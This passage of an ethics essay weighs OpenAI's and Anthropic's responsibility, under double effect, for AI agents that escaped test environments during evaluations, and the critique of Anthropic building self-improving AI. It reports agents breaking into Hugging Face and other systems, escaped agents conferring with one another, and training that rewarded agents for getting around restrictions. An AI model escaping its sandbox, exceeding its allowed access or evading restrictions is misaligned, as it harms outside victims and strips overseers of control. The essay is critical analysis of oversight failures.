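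Anthropic also had a general reason to worry. In early April it had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Reassigning so many people is a real sacrifice, but it also makes the oversight harder to excuse, because a company making such a broad effort to improve security should remember the evaluations that others run for it.

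It isn't obvious which company did worse, but OpenAI has the weaker excuse. Its staff saw signs of trouble and carried on, while Anthropic's staff didn't see them for three months. Both companies failed in their duty to investigate.

### Whether a safety purpose justifies more

Under the proportionality condition, learning what a model can do before the public gets it justifies more risk than making a chatbot more agreeable. This aim also explains why the companies switched off some protections. Anthropic wanted to measure what its models could do without the filters that block misuse, so it had to turn those filters off.

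OpenAI's safety purpose applies to less of its conduct than it may seem to. Agents first reached the internet during training runs for research models, before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting around restrictions. These runs were part of making models more capable, so OpenAI can't defend them by pointing to the value of safety tests.

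Even for the tests themselves, a good purpose justifies only the danger it requires. A firearms inspector has to fire real bullets, but she can put a wall behind the target. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning. Using it on these tests would not have spoiled the measurement, but OpenAI hadn't done so. The company now says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

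OpenAI could also have chosen the tasks more carefully. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the escaped agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have had a drawback, because hard tasks show the limits of a model's abilities. Letting the agents give up on a task would have had a much smaller drawback.

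Anthropic could have stated clearly which systems were off limits, and it thinks this might have prevented the intrusions. So both companies failed the minimisation condition, however good their purpose was. Their purpose arguably makes the failure worse, because people who test a model on the suspicion that it may be dangerous can't justifiably plan the test as if it were harmless.

Both companies behaved better afterwards. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, and later paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage. This supports the view that nobody wanted the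 intrusions, but the victim's later goodwill doesn't count as prior consent.

The European Commission may have to decide whether research deserves special legal treatment. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose, but it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient, so it sent formal requests for information. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that the Commission's first requests to developers cover security and how companies monitor the use of their models, among other topics.

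The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Whatever the Act turns out to mean, a moral exemption for research would make sense only while the danger stays in the laboratory, and Hugging Face's users had not joined an experiment.

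Defenders and critics of double effect should agree about most of this, since nobody intended the harm and the same precautions were missing whichever theory one applies. They may still disagree about how serious the failures were. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. That seems a better way to judge it than by the damage, which was some stolen data and a lot of repair work, because the companies did not choose how far their agents would go once they were out.

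### Building what one warns about

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say it is racing to be first with self-improving AI, despite its own warning that such systems could "concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

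*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The share sale still raised over $81 billion. One signatory is Jeff McMahan, whose version of double effect fits companies better than Quinn's does. We can't infer from his signature how he would apply his theory to Anthropic, but signing is compatible with the theory, because someone can think that a company uses nobody's death as a means and still call it reckless.

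The length of the list is weak evidence, because the signatories have different worries. Some want AI development to stop, and others want it to go as fast as possible. A few have founded or led AI companies and might be glad to see Anthropic become less popular.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls its decision to develop AI a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay the company published in 2023, adds that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study those dangers. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

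Anthropic also expects large benefits. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic says that AI capable of building itself could bring "enormous good" in science and healthcare. In the same passage, Anthropic warns that such AI might increase the risk of humans losing control, which shows that the company foresees the danger.

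The signatories name two harms, and the test for means and side effects treats them differently. An AI system that escaped human control would ruin Anthropic's plans, so that harm is a side effect. The other harm concerns power. Anthropic argues that it has to be near the front to study the most capable systems and influence the rest of the industry, so it needs some power and intends to have it as a means to those goals.

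Influence isn't a harm if a company earns it by setting a good example, but dominance over everyone else would be. To find out which Anthropic is pursuing, we can ask whether it would give up its chance of a lead if the world could be safe without one. In August, Anthropic gave some evidence that it would, by saying that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. But a slowdown would also help preserve the existing ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top.

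Other evidence suggests that Anthropic wants to be ahead. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. An advantage is worth having only if competitors lack it, so a lead over rivals is a means to the commercial part of the plan. The same is true of almost any company, and it is harmless with most products, but it would be much less innocent with a technology that Anthropic itself thinks could concentrate power. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warns of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic could fit that description even if it sincerely wants safety.

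If the charge about safety branding is true, the branding would be a case of direct agency. A company that attracts people with promises it doesn't mean to keep is using them, much as Jack used Sam in the library. Investors have the weakest complaint, since Anthropic gave them 93 pages of risks. An engineer who took the job because of the promise to pause has a stronger one. But to show that Anthropic used her, she would need evidence that it never meant to keep the promise, because a company can change its mind honestly. The signatories also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". That is unfair about the pause, because Anthropic published the new policy and newspapers reported the change.

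### Whether Anthropic makes the field safer

If Kaplan is right that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop, the reason must be that its rivals would soon build much the same systems and provide most of the same cures. Anthropic can therefore claim only the good that would not happen without it, and most of that has to come from making the whole field safer.

Anthropic's argument requires good practice to spread between AI companies, and there is some evidence that it does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic published its own. The summer's incidents are further evidence, since Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In that case, though, good practice spread to Anthropic from OpenAI, the company that Anthropic's founders had left.

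Critics can reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. If Anthropic's models push its rivals to release theirs six months earlier, the lost time might matter more than a better framework. Both effects are probably real, and it is very hard to tell which is larger.

Anthropic's actions regarding its rivals are easier to judge. The Center for AI Safety also charges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If this is right, it is worse than dropping the promise to pause, because it would undermine Anthropic's excuse about its rivals. Anthropic can point to the industry-wide testing rules it proposed in June. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare the bills with the changes Anthropic asked for. A company can oppose a badly written bill in good faith, but not if it opposes every bill that would slow it down.

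ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* makes a related complaint about the June essay. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, and many newspapers reported this as a call for a pause. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, considers the wording deliberately vague. ControlAI is right that wanting an option is different from wanting to use it. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic as wanting AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, which is more than most companies ask of themselves.

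City AM reports that a spokesperson answered similar criticism in September by saying Anthropic had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". Openness helps the public object, and Foot's merchants would have killed far fewer people if they had labelled their oil. But a warning protects people only if they can refuse the product, and the farmer who has never used a computer can't refuse the risk Anthropic describes.

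Two reasonable people could accept all of these facts and still disagree. One might think that powerful AI will arrive soon whatever Anthropic does, and judge the company like a surgeon who offers a dangerous operation to a dying patient. The other might think that Anthropic is helping to cause the illness. Any disagreement about double effect will matter less, because someone who gives extra weight to the harm a company causes itself will want a larger reduction in total risk before approving, but will still need an estimate of that reduction. Anthropic has the most information about its own systems and a large financial stake in the answer, so it should have to show that its participation makes people safer, rather than its critics having to prove the opposite.

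### Which step decided each case

| Conduct | Step that mattered most | Evidence that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and people in distress | Minimising the harm, unless compulsive use was a means | Internal records of why managers changed particular rules |
| Agents that left test environments | Minimising the harm | Proof that closer monitoring would have ruined the tests |
| Building systems while warning of catastrophe | Weighing the benefits against what rivals would do anyway | A credible estimate of the total risk with and without the company |

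The distinction between means and side effects could still change the verdict on chatbots. If OpenAI's managers relied on people's inability to stop using ChatGPT, a defender of double effect would object even if ChatGPT did a great deal of good. The distinction made almost no difference in the case of the escaped agents, because leaving out easy precautions is wrong on every theory considered here. In Anthropic's case, it separated the risk of losing control of AI from the pursuit of power, but it couldn't determine whether the company should be building such systems.

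The cases also differ in how much an outsider can find out. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about the escaped agents for anyone to see which precautions were missing. A court can order OpenAI to hand over its records about ChatGPT. But nobody can observe what the world would be like without Anthropic. The judgement about that case will therefore keep depending on forecasts, many of them made by people who work for AI companies or campaign against them.
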